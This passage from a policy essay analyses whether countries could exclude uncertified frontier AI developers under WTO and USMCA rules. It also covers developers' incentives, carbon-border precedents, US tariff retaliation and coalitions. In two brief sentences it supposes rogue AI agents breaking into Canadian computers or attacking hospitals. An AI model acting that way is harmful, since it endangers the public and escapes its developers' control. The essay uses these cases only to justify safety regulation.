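Even a developer that refuses to change loses income when it leaves a market. This leaves less money for chips and researchers, but it may not slow the developer's work, because leading developers also use investors' money to pay for training. Anthropic has spent far more on computing over the past three years than it earned in revenue, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in the company and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion.

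Investors care about future sales, so losing a market would make it more expensive for a developer to raise money. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion shortly before its planned stock-market listing. At that price, the company could raise $60 billion by selling 4% of its shares. If losing a market reduced its value by 15%, it would have to sell about 4.7%. The existing owners would be much poorer, but the company would still have $60 billion to spend on training. Investors' estimates had just fallen from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, a bigger drop than the 15% in this example.

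Losing customers might even leave more computing power for training. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to computing over a decade, and it must pay for much of that capacity whether or not it uses it. If it lost its European customers, it could use the chips that had served them for research. A developer with more demand than it can serve could instead sell the capacity to customers elsewhere and lose little revenue.

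The argument is stronger for a smaller developer that depends on its sales, or for any developer if investors become reluctant to fund AI. Exclusion could then delay the developer's next model or force it to train a smaller one. Its former customers would probably spend much of their money on admitted models instead, so exclusion might mainly move business from developers that refused the safety standard to those that accepted it. Total spending on frontier training might hardly fall, but developers that allow inspections would control more of it.

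## Would World Trade Organization rules allow it?

Suppose Canada bans AI services from every developer that lacks an accepted safety certificate, and the Indian company that trains its models in Malaysia has none. Only governments can bring cases to the World Trade Organization (WTO), so the company could not file a complaint itself. If the Indian government did, a panel of trade experts would decide whether Canada had broken its promises to other members.

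The result would depend largely on how Canada awards certificates. If any developer can earn one by passing inspections, Canada has a fair chance of winning. If it certifies only whole countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, it would probably breach at least one basic duty. It would then have to rely on the exceptions that WTO treaties allow for purposes such as health and public order.

### Is AI a good or a service?

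The WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Sekine assumes in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that either can apply to AI. A car with automated driving is a good, while an online chatbot is a service. Lawyers disagree about which treaty covers things that a company can supply in both forms, such as navigation software, which comes as a device or an app. An open-weight model raises the same difficulty, since a developer could ship it on a disk or offer it as a download. The EU argues that GATS covers such cases, even though its AI Act mostly treats AI systems as products.

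The distinction between goods and services affects what a government may ban. For goods, the main test is whether foreign producers are treated equally, and a country that bans a dangerous toy, whether imported or made at home, has usually met it. Under GATS, which covers services, a ban can breach a country's duties even if it applies to everyone. Irwin and Weiler (2008) draw this contrast in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)* when discussing *US–Gambling*, the leading case on online bans.

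### Did the country promise to open this sector?

GATS is less demanding than GATT in another respect. As UNCTAD explains, only a few of its duties apply to all services. The most important ones apply only to sectors that a country has chosen to open, which it lists in a schedule.

The EU and the United States both opened computer services, including data processing, to foreign suppliers in the 1990s. A general-purpose model probably counts as a computer service, but a government could argue that an AI tutor supplies education, a sector fewer countries have opened.

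WTO commitments made in the 1990s probably cover chatbots, even though nobody had them in mind at the time. In 2009 WTO judges held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online, because the wording was general enough for its meaning to change over time. Trager and colleagues rely on that ruling to argue that trade law applies to AI, though they concede that this is debatable.

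The United States made a similar argument in *US–Gambling* and lost. Antigua and Barbuda, which had a large online betting industry, had complained about American laws against remote gambling. The United States had agreed to open "other recreational services (except sporting)" but said it had never meant to include gambling. In 2005 the WTO Appellate Body read the entry alongside the lists and guidelines that the negotiators had used, and concluded that gambling was included.

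A country can withdraw a commitment if it compensates the members that lose from the withdrawal. In 2007, the United States moved to withdraw its commitment on gambling and offered the EU and others better access to sectors such as warehousing and technical testing. Withdrawing a commitment on computer services would require far more compensation because that commitment covers much of the trade in software.

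### What Canada would owe foreign developers

If Canada's schedule opens the sector without limits, Canada has a duty of market access and cannot cap the number of suppliers or the amount they supply. The WTO Appellate Body ruled that a complete ban is a "zero quota", rejecting the United States' argument that its gambling laws could not be a cap because they contained no number. A country can also breach this duty by banning only one means of delivery, such as the internet.

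According to an analysis by the American Society of International Law, this ruling turns a rule about how companies supply a service into a quota merely because the rule keeps foreign suppliers out. That objection matters here because a safety condition on AI is also a rule about how companies work. But the judges declined to draw a general line between limits on quantity and standards of quality, and WTO guidelines treat minimum licensing requirements as standards. A certificate that any developer can earn is therefore probably not a quota.

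Certifying whole countries is harder to defend. If Canada has not certified India, it admits zero Indian suppliers, however safe their models are. The negotiators' guidelines gave nationality requirements as an example of a zero quota, and the judges relied on that example.

Canada might try to avoid the problem by regulating buyers, for instance by forbidding Canadian firms from using uncertified models. In *US–Gambling*, the original panel found that state laws aimed at gamblers rather than betting companies did not breach market-access rules. The Appellate Body dealt with those laws on other grounds, so the question remains open.

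Even if the certificate is not a quota, Canada must keep its standards reasonable. In sectors a country has opened, GATS restricts licensing rules and technical standards that are more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. Sekine thinks parts of the AI Act, such as the requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, probably count as technical standards.

The duty of national treatment requires Canada to treat foreign suppliers no worse than similar domestic ones, so it would have to put Canadian developers through the same inspections as foreign ones. Aaronson (2025) warns in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that governments may breach trade rules by shaping AI regulation to suit local developers. Identical rules can also have unequal effects. A Toronto laboratory can always admit Canadian inspectors, whereas a laboratory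 in Bangalore may need its government's permission.

Canada must treat all members equally, whether or not it has opened the sector. Under this rule, known as most-favoured-nation treatment, it cannot treat Indian suppliers worse than similar French ones.

A separate GATS article on recognition lets Canada, for example, accept a French regulator's approval in place of its own. But Canada must then give India an adequate opportunity to show that Indian rules are just as good, and Canada cannot use recognition to discriminate between countries.

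| Duty | Where it applies | If Canada certifies developers | If Canada certifies countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Sectors Canada has opened | Probably no breach | Probable breach |
| National treatment | Sectors Canada has opened | No breach if Canadian developers pass the same inspections | Doubtful, because a careful foreign developer can fail through no fault of its own |
| Equal treatment of all members | All services | No breach if the criteria are the same | Depends on whether the services are "like" |
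| Fair recognition of foreign standards | All services | Matters only if Canada accepts foreign regulators' findings | Breach if some countries get no chance to qualify |

Canada would have more freedom over its own purchases. The GATS text in the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, published by the Organization of American States, exempts services that a government buys for its own use from the first three duties. Canada could therefore exclude uncertified AI from its ministries without breaching those duties, although countries that have joined the WTO's separate agreement on procurement have further obligations.

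### Are certified and uncertified AI services alike?

The duties of national treatment and equal treatment of members apply only between "like" services and suppliers. If an uncertified model differs enough from a certified one, Canada can treat them differently without breaching either duty.

The nearest case is *Argentina–Financial Services*. Argentina divided countries into those that shared tax information with it and those that did not, and taxed some payments to the second group more heavily. Panama complained, and in 2015 a WTO panel held that services from the two groups were alike because the difference in treatment was linked to the services' origin.

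The Appellate Body overturned that finding in 2016. It held that a panel can presume two services to be alike only if a country distinguishes between them purely by origin. Argentina had distinguished between services by what each government did about tax information, so the panel should have compared the services themselves and how they competed. The Appellate Body did not find that the services were different. It also held that a country's reasons for treating like services differently should be considered under the exceptions.

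Canada could argue that it too judges governments by what they do, not only by who they are. India would reply by showing that the excluded model competes with admitted ones. If businesses switch between them when prices change, a panel would probably find the models alike.

Canada's position would be stronger if the models themselves behaved differently from one another. When Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body held in 2001 that the health risk helped to distinguish asbestos from safer fibres. Risk could similarly help to distinguish a model that readily helps users make a toxin from one that refuses.

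WTO rules make it much harder to distinguish between two models that behave identically but come from laboratories with different safety practices. Trade lawyers have argued about such process-based conditions since 1991, when a GATT panel ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna. The United States imposed the ban because the Mexican fleet killed too many dolphins, but the panel held that this had no effect on tuna as a product. GATT members never adopted the report, so it was not binding.

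Defenders of process-based conditions argue that some of the worst harm happens during production, and that governments can't address it if they can consider only the finished product. Critics fear that large importers could use such conditions to dictate other countries' laws. If Canada can exclude AI because of how a laboratory contains its experiments, another country might exclude it because of the laboratory's working hours.

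The wording of GATS may help Canada because its non-discrimination duties require comparing suppliers as well as services. A panel might therefore give a developer's conduct more weight than it would give a fishing fleet's methods in a dispute over goods. No WTO panel has yet ruled on this for AI.

### Is the ban necessary?

If Canada has breached a duty, it can still win under the general exceptions in Article XIV of GATS. These cover measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health, or to enforce certain laws, including safety laws. The public order exception applies only where there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

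The WTO Appellate Body set out in *US–Gambling* how to decide whether a measure is necessary. A panel considers how important the objective is, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much trade it restricts. It then compares the measure with any less restrictive alternative that the complaining country proposes. To count as necessary, a measure must be much closer to indispensable than to merely useful.

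The country defending its measure does not have to rule out every possible alternative. Canada would first present evidence that its ban is necessary. If India then proposed an alternative, Canada would have to show that it could not reasonably adopt the alternative, for example because of prohibitive cost or serious technical difficulty. Canada could also reject any alternative that gave less protection than it had chosen.

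Canada could easily show that preventing a catastrophe is important, but it would also need evidence linking each danger to the services it bans. In *US–Gambling*, the panel accepted such evidence on fraud, money laundering, and compulsive and underage gambling, but not on organized crime, because the United States had not shown that remote gambling was especially vulnerable to it. Canada should therefore present separate evidence on cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control, since a general warning about AI might not be enough.

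The ban could still be legal even if some people evaded it. The United States did not have to show that its laws had stopped online betting, though the judges agreed that a complete ban must contribute to the government's aims at least to some extent. They noted that remote gambling is fast, international and largely anonymous, and that new suppliers can easily enter the business. These features, most of which AI services share, make a ban easier to evade, but they also helped the United States justify a strict one.

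India would have a better argument if Canada left an obvious gap, such as banning a company's paid service but letting Canadian cloud companies run the same model from downloaded weights. The ban would then do little to keep the model from Canadian criminals, and a panel might doubt that the ban is necessary.

The required contribution also depends on the ban's stated purpose. A ban meant to keep a dangerous model away from Canadian residents can help even if the developer changes nothing. But if Canada says the purpose is to make foreign laboratories safer, it must explain why they would respond. The hypothetical developer in the previous section would comply everywhere only if the regulating country supplied more than 20% of its revenue. If developers would rather leave the Canadian market than comply, Canada would struggle to show that a ban changes their conduct abroad. The EU or the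 United States could make a more convincing case.

Canada would not have to wait for results. In a dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted in 2007 that a government can rely on sound reasoning and projections. It cited measures against climate change as an example of policies whose effects may take years to appear. That helps a government trying to prevent a rare catastrophe, for which there may never be any data.

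India would probably propose several alternatives.

| Alternative to certifying countries | Would it protect Canada as well? |
|---|---|
| Certify each developer | Often yes, unless the developer's government keeps inspectors out |
| Test only the model on sale | Perhaps, if Canada wants only to protect users; no, if it also wants to prevent accidents in the laboratory |
| Charge a levy | No, because a dangerous model could stay on sale |
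| Require warning labels | No, because a warning does not stop someone who wants to do harm |

Certifying developers is the alternative Canada would find hardest to argue against, because it would let the careful Indian company sell while keeping careless ones out. Canada could say that it cannot inspect laboratories without India's consent, but that argument fails if India consents.

### The horse-racing exemption and the shrimp ban

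A necessary measure can still fail if a country applies it with arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or uses it as a disguised restriction on trade. The United States passed the necessity test in *US–Gambling* and then lost on this point.

The United States had claimed that its laws banned remote betting by both American and foreign companies. But another law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or over the internet. The judges held that the United States had not shown that foreign companies could do the same. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group critical of the WTO, says a later panel rejected the American defence for the same reason.

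The Appellate Body was more forgiving about uneven enforcement. Antigua had named four American betting companies that had escaped prosecution, while an Antiguan operator had been convicted. The panel held this against the United States, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding because a handful of cases is weak evidence without information on the overall pattern of enforcement. Canada could probably investigate an Indian developer before a Canadian one without losing its case. Its defence would be weaker if its law exempted Canadian research laboratories from inspections that Indian laboratories had to pass.

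*US–Shrimp* is even closer to a ban on imports from uncertified countries. American law barred shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles as American boats did, mainly by using nets with an escape hatch for turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could act to protect turtles, but objected to how it had done so.

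In practice, the United States had required other countries to adopt the same programme as its own, without asking whether other methods would work as well in their waters. It turned away shrimp caught with the right nets if they came from an uncertified country. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four complainants. Caribbean countries had three years to adapt, while the complainants had about four months. Officials also refused certificates without a formal hearing, written reasons or any appeal.

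The United States kept the law but applied it differently. Countries could now qualify with a different but comparably effective programme, and the government made serious efforts to negotiate a turtle agreement in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia challenged the revised scheme and lost in 2001. The judges held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before enforcing the ban.

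This seems to conflict with *US–Gambling*, where the Appellate Body rejected the panel's view that the United States should have consulted Antigua first. It reasoned that talks are not an alternative under the necessity test, because nobody can compare a ban with talks whose outcome is unknown. But a country that negotiates seriously with some members and ignores others may still be discriminating between them.

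Canada could follow the American example by accepting any regulatory system that achieves comparable safety. It should offer India the same talks and the same time to adapt as it offers France, explain any refusal of a certificate, and allow an appeal. Supporters of country certification would find it hardest to let a careful developer qualify even if its government does not. That would make the ban easier to defend but would put less pressure on the government.

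The judges in the shrimp case did not settle whether a country may protect something outside its borders, because the turtles migrated through American waters, which was enough of a connection. A rogue AI agent that broke into Canadian computers would create a similar connection, so Canada could argue that it was protecting its own residents from what happens in a laboratory abroad.

### Could Canada call it a matter of national security?

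GATS has a separate security exception. A country that qualifies for it does not have to pass the necessity test or show that it avoided arbitrary discrimination. It may take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations.

Governments have long disagreed about who decides whether those circumstances exist. The United States says each country decides for itself. A panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. The panel held that it could decide whether there was an emergency, and found that there was one. It ruled for Russia, which could then largely judge for itself what its security required, as long as it acted in good faith and its measures had some plausible connection to the emergency.

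The United States lost on this point in 2022, after it required goods from Hong Kong to be labelled as coming from China. As Sekine notes, the panel accepted that an emergency need not involve defence or military interests. But it found that relations had not deteriorated enough to be an emergency. The United States appealed to an Appellate Body that no longer has any judges, so the ruling never took effect.

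Canada would therefore find it hard to justify a permanent certification scheme this way. Fear of a future catastrophe is not an emergency in relations between countries. If AI agents from a foreign laboratory attacked Canadian hospitals and the laboratory's government refused to stop them, Canada would have a much stronger argument, but probably only while the crisis lasted.

Sekine mentions two other routes. The first covers services that supply a military establishment, so it would not apply to most commercial AI. The second covers action under a country's United Nations obligations to maintain peace and security. Canada could rely on the second route if the Security Council ordered members to block uncertified AI, but the United States and China could each veto such an order.

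### Two views of the law

Trager and colleagues consider controls on AI imports "prima facie" compatible with trade law, meaning the controls appear lawful unless someone proves otherwise. They expect the controls to pass the necessity test if they are effective against the risks. They also point to the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which favours rules based on international standards.

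Sekine thinks that WTO rules can also accommodate the EU's AI Act. But he doubts that they suit AI, because governments have to rely heavily on exceptions, which lead to a yes-or-no verdict. He would prefer newer rules written for digital trade to GATS, which dates from 1994.

The two views are closer than they seem, because Trager and colleagues assume that countries have already agreed on a standard. If Canada wrote its own, it would lose much of the support they describe. An agreed standard might not help either if only a few allies wrote it. The agreement on technical barriers covers only goods. For services, the corresponding provision in GATS gives weight to standards from organizations that all WTO members can join, so a standard from a club that admits members by invitation would not qualify.

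The optimistic view is therefore more convincing for a scheme with an open standard, inspections that individual developers can pass, and no exemptions for domestic laboratories. It is least convincing when a single country excludes whole nations under its own rules. Even with a good design, a government would not know whether it had complied with WTO rules until a panel had weighed the evidence, perhaps years after the ban began. Sekine's complaint is strongest on this point, because developers and regulators would have to plan without knowing whether the ban was legal.

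### Complaints about carbon, silence about ozone

A dispute over the EU's carbon border charge could produce the next important ruling on process-based conditions, because the charge on steel, for example, depends on production emissions that can't be detected in the steel itself. Russia requested consultations with the EU in May 2025, the first step in a WTO dispute, and argued that the charge is a trade restriction disguised as climate policy. The case appears not to have produced a ruling by late 2026. India and China have also criticised the charge at the WTO.

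Magnaghi argues in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* that the EU's CBAM breaches GATT's duties of non-discrimination in several ways, including how officials calculate emissions and which carbon costs importers can deduct. Poor countries can also rarely qualify for the exemption for countries linked to the EU's carbon market. In her view, judges should interpret the ban on arbitrary discrimination in light of the climate-law principle that countries' duties depend on their responsibilities and capabilities.

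The EU's main defence is that its own producers pay the same carbon price. Le Blanc and de Leon Mendoza (2023), two lawyers writing before the EU adopted the charge, thought the planned version might burden the least developed countries unequally but did not appear discriminatory. They expected the outcome to depend on how the EU applied it.

A poor country with one promising AI developer may not be able to afford a safety regulator, just as a poor steel-producing country may not be able to run a carbon market. Canada could answer much of this objection by offering to inspect the developer itself or by helping to train local officials.

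The Montreal Protocol went much further than the carbon charge by banning trade with non-parties, yet no government brought a formal GATT or WTO complaint against it. A lawyer from the GATT secretariat had advised the negotiators that they could probably justify the ban under the exceptions. The treaty's exemption for non-parties that made the required cuts would have strengthened that defence.

The lack of complaints is encouraging but proves little about the law, because most countries that might have complained joined the treaty instead. The ban on trade in HFCs that begins in 2033 could test the law if any WTO member is still outside the Kigali Amendment by then.

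## What do digital trade agreements and retaliation add?

Canada has also made promises about digital trade outside the WTO's core treaties, including some to the United States, its largest trading partner. These promises affect how Canada could collect a levy on AI and what its inspectors could demand to see. A government that taxes or excludes American AI may also face American tariffs, even if its actions are legal.

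### The lapsed ban on customs duties

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and streamed films. They usually renewed this moratorium every two years. The moratorium was a political commitment, so no government could bring a WTO case over a breach (Jose 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*).

Members never agreed on what counted as an electronic transmission, so it was unclear whether a government could charge duty on, say, a $20 monthly subscription to a foreign chatbot. Indonesia thought the moratorium covered only the signal that carries the content, which would have allowed the duty. Others thought it covered products once sold on paper or disk, but not services, so it probably would not have covered the chatbot. The United States wanted it to cover all content, which would have made the subscription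 duty-free.

India and some other developing countries opposed the moratorium because it cost them revenue. A United Nations paper put developing countries' potential loss at $10 billion in 2017, according to Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026). An OECD study found that value-added tax on imported digital services could make up most of the loss.

The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions expired after the organization's ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026. The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Turkey would accept only two years. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames those two countries for blocking a text that 164 members supported. The moratorium had also lapsed in 1999 and 2003, and members later revived it. It was still lapsed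 in October 2026, after another meeting ended without a decision, according to *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026).

Since May 2026, 23 WTO members have pledged not to charge each other customs duties on electronic transmissions. More than 60 members, covering about 70% of world trade according to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2026), plan to bring a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce into force. Its text (WTO, *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce*, 2024) bans customs duties on transmissions and their content but lets members charge internal taxes. It has no clauses on source code, data flows or server locations. The United States withdrew its support for such clauses in the WTO talks in 2023, saying it wanted room to regulate technology companies.

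The agreement takes effect once 45 members have accepted it, which its supporters hope will happen by mid-2027 (PortCalls' *WTO members adopt e-commerce rules pathway*). Its legal status is disputed. India and Pakistan question whether the group can use WTO staff and institutions without every member's consent, and the United States says that it is not a WTO agreement (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)).

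### Would a levy on AI be a customs duty?

In a 2008 ruling on Chinese charges on imported car parts, the WTO Appellate Body explained how to tell a customs duty from an internal tax. Whatever the government calls it, a charge is a customs duty if a company owes it because it imported something, and an internal tax if the company owes it because of something that happens inside the country, such as a sale.

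A levy on every AI subscription sold in Canada, whether the developer is Canadian or foreign, would probably be an internal tax. A border adjustment is harder to classify because only foreign developers pay it. But Canada could get the same result by charging every seller and giving credit for taxes already paid.

Suppose Canada adopts the data-centre tax from the earlier example, which costs domestic AI providers 5 cents per dollar of sales, while a foreign rival pays 1 cent at home. Canada also charges both providers a levy of 5 cents per dollar when they sell a subscription, minus a credit for the tax they have already paid. The domestic provider owes nothing more, and the foreign one owes 4 cents, as it would under a border adjustment. Canada would have to make the credit as easy for foreign firms to claim as for domestic ones, or the levy could still be discriminatory.

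A market-access condition is not a charge, so promises about customs duties do not restrict it. Other clauses in digital trade agreements might.

### Source code, data and servers

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, has some of the strictest rules on digital trade. Its digital chapter, published as the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), forbids governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" as a condition of sale. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. It is meant to stop governments from making companies hand over trade secrets in return for market access.

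Regulators and courts can still demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The clause protects only software owned by people or companies from another member country, so it would cover OpenAI or Google in Canada, but not the Indian company in the earlier example.

Whether Canada's licensing scheme breached the clause would depend on what inspectors asked an American developer for before it could sell a model.

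| What Canada demands before sale | Likely result under the clause |
|---|---|
| A chance to question the running model | No breach |
| Incident logs and records of what agents did | No breach, unless they contain source code |
| The model's weights | Unclear |
| Training code for one named model, for a safety review | Probably no breach, if the review counts as a specific examination |
| Training code from every developer, to keep on file | Probable breach |

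The agreement does not mention a model's trained weights. Developers store them separately from the code that runs the model, so the clause, read literally, does not protect them. A developer could argue that the weights are its most valuable secret and a clause protecting only the code would be almost useless for AI. The three governments are reviewing the agreement, and ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change.

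The exception is also open to interpretation. Public Citizen (2025) reads it as requiring a regulator to open a specific investigation before seeing the code, which may be too late to prevent harm. It adds that a regulator may need the code to find grounds for an investigation, and that the clause makes independent audits harder. This reading is probably too narrow, because the exception also covers an "inspection" or "examination", neither of which requires evidence of harm. CCIA (2025), a trade association that represents large technology companies, says the agreement's digital rules have proved flexible enough for governments to change their laws. Canada could avoid most of the uncertainty by relying on tests and records in routine cases, and asking for code only when it examines a particular model or incident.

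A ban on a foreign chatbot might also restrict data flows, since customers have to send it their questions. USMCA protects cross-border data transfers but allows restrictions that serve a legitimate public policy objective if they pass tests much like those in the GATS exceptions.

The rule on servers is stricter. Canada cannot require an American developer to use Canadian data centres as a condition of doing business in the country, and the clause has no public-policy exception of its own. Canadian inspectors could have searched local servers without another government's help. Canada could instead require the developer to preserve its records and send copies.

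These digital rules don't apply to government procurement, so Canada could require the AI its ministries buy to run on servers in Canada. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) treats this exemption as a flaw in the agreement.

### What happens after a ruling?

The loser of a WTO case can appeal, and the panel's ruling does not become binding while the appeal is pending. The United States has blocked the appointment of new appeal judges since 2017, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few to hear a case. It now has none, so a government that loses can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing.

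Governments still bring cases to the WTO. In September 2026 it set up a panel to hear Russia's complaint about the EU's carbon border charge, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026). If the EU lost, it could block the ruling by appealing, as it did in 2020 in an earlier Russian case.

Canada, China, the EU, Japan and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. If China challenged Canada's AI rules, Canada would have to accept a final ruling. India and the United States have not joined, so Canada could still block an unfavourable ruling in a case brought by either.

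The force of even a final WTO ruling depends on the winner's ability to retaliate. When the United States did not comply with the ruling on online gambling, Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 WTO arbitrators allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, which was too little to make the United States change its law.

A large country can retaliate without waiting for a WTO ruling. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative put tariffs on goods from a country whose practices it considers harmful to American commerce and either unreasonable or discriminatory. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules, but the United States appealed and kept them. If Canada faced similar tariffs over its AI rules, it could win a WTO case and still face the tariffs.

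USMCA has its own panels, whose rulings governments cannot appeal, but enforcement still depends on the countries' relative power. In December 2024 a panel ruled against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn, and Mexico withdrew them within months. Two years earlier, the United States lost a case about car parts to Mexico and Canada but did not change its rules.

### How the United States has responded to foreign digital rules

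In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed.

The tax was small compared with the trade at risk. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canadian companies sold nearly C$600 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. A 1% tariff on those goods would have raised nearly C$6 billion a year, about four times as much as the tax, although American buyers would have paid part of it.

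India abolished its 6% tax on online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks with the United States. By the end of August, most Indian exports faced American tariffs of 50%, half of which Trump imposed because India bought Russian oil. Dropping the tax did not protect India from tariffs over other disputes.

The EU gave up less. In July 2025 the European Commission left a digital tax out of its budget proposal. A month later, in a joint statement with the United States, the EU promised not to charge large online companies for the traffic they send over telecoms networks, and both sides promised not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. But the EU refused to change the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act, its law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms.

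Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips against countries with digital taxes or regulations. In December the US Trade Representative warned that European service companies could face fees or restrictions in retaliation for EU rules, and named the French AI developer Mistral among them. A threat to withhold chips would be especially serious for a country that wanted to develop its own AI or run models on its own servers.

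In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. His administration has since turned to Section 301, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that he also threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, which tax large technology companies' revenue from local users.

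In July 2026 some American lawmakers asked for a Section 301 investigation of the EU's two platform laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Days later, just after the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, Trump said that he would open an investigation of the EU and was considering a tariff (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

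In November 2026, the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs in response to surplus factory capacity, not digital rules. It proposed a rate of up to 15% for the EU, or 20% if the United States found consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. If the United States counted the EU's 2025 promises on digital trade among those commitments, a dispute over technology could raise the tariff on European cars.

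The United States has also written digital commitments into trade deals. Jose cites the research project Digital Policy Alert, which analyzed nine such deals and found that the other governments had accepted the commitments under the threat of higher tariffs on their goods and had not received similar commitments in return. The subjects included digital taxes, data flows and conditions on market access. Jose warns that some of these deals may lack the usual exceptions in trade treaties. A signatory's AI licensing scheme could then breach such a deal even if WTO rules allowed the scheme.

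American pressure has so far worked better against taxes than against regulation, though some taxes have survived. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. In November 2026 the president of the European Council, António Costa, revived the idea of an EU-wide tax, which every member state would have to approve (TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*).

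None of these disputes was about a safety standard for frontier AI, so they are an imperfect guide to how the United States would react to one. A levy on American developers' revenue would closely resemble the taxes the United States has already attacked. Safety tests might cause less trouble if American developers could pass them easily, but shutting out a leading American model would probably provoke a strong response.

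Retaliation could also weaken support for the rule at home. If the United States taxed Canadian steel in response to a Canadian AI safety standard, Canada's steelmakers would have a reason to lobby against a rule that otherwise wouldn't affect them.

### Are these rules protectionist?

The US State Department says that digital services taxes unfairly target American companies and hurt consumers. Costa's proposed tax would apply to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million in Europe. Amazon, Google and Meta exceed both thresholds, while many of their smaller European rivals do not. CCIA similarly calls Canada's laws on streaming and online news discriminatory, along with Mexico's rules on cloud services for financial firms.

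Defenders reply that the rules apply to every company above the threshold, wherever it is based. France's 2019 digital tax, for example, covered about 30 companies, including the French advertising firm Criteo. Some EU diplomats quoted by TechCentral.ie add that big technology companies profit from the European market but pay too little tax there.

The nationality of the companies affected is not enough to show that a rule discriminates against foreign companies. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so any rule on frontier AI will mainly affect them, just as a rule on large passenger jets mainly affects Boeing and Airbus. A neutrally worded rule can still discriminate, because a government can set a threshold just high enough to exempt its own developers.

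Suppose Canada's largest developer trained its best model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, its American rivals used more than 10²⁶, and Canada required a licence only above 3 × 10²⁵. Exempting the Canadian model would be reasonable if tests showed that models below the threshold were much less able to help with a cyberattack or the creation of a pathogen, but the threshold would look like protectionism if the Canadian model proved as dangerous as the American ones.

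The regulator's decisions would provide further evidence. The regulator could have outside experts score models without knowing who made them, then publish the scores with its decisions. If a Canadian and an American model got the same score, but the regulator admitted one in a month and made the other wait nine, it would have to explain why. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, such comparisons could not prove much statistically, so the written reasons for each decision would matter more than the averages.

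It would also matter whether Canada had assessed the risk before it wrote the rule. Mexico defended its restrictions on genetically modified corn as health protection, but the USMCA panel found that Mexico had not based them on a proper risk assessment. Canada could avoid that mistake if, before adopting the rule, it published the evidence it would need for the WTO's necessity test.

The most convincing evidence that Canada was not just protecting its industry would be a decision that hurt a domestic developer, such as refusing a licence to the country's leading AI company after it failed the tests. Such a decision might still not prevent American tariffs, because Section 301 also covers practices that the United States considers unreasonable, even if they apply equally to domestic and foreign companies.

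## Can one country do this alone, or does it take a coalition?

Canada buys too little AI to change how most foreign laboratories work, and it couldn't ignore a threat of tariffs from the United States because it exports so much there. Both problems would shrink if it joined a group of countries that shared one safety standard and one list of AI systems allowed into their markets.

The hypothetical developer from earlier has revenue of 100 a year, keeps 40% of it as profit after the cost of serving customers, and would pay 8 to meet a safety standard everywhere. Suppose three countries each supply 10% of its revenue. If only one requires the standard, the developer leaves that country, because it loses 4 in profit by leaving and would pay 8 to stay. If all three require the standard and accept the same certificate, the developer complies, because paying 8 once protects 12 in profit. If they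 write different rules, and each additional set costs another 3, complying with all three costs 14 and the developer leaves all three countries.

A shared list also stops a company in one member country from selling the others a product built on a model they have excluded. But a careless regulator in one country could admit a dangerous model to all of them.

The harder problem is getting countries to join and stay, since each would prefer the others to bear the cost.

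### Nordhaus's climate club

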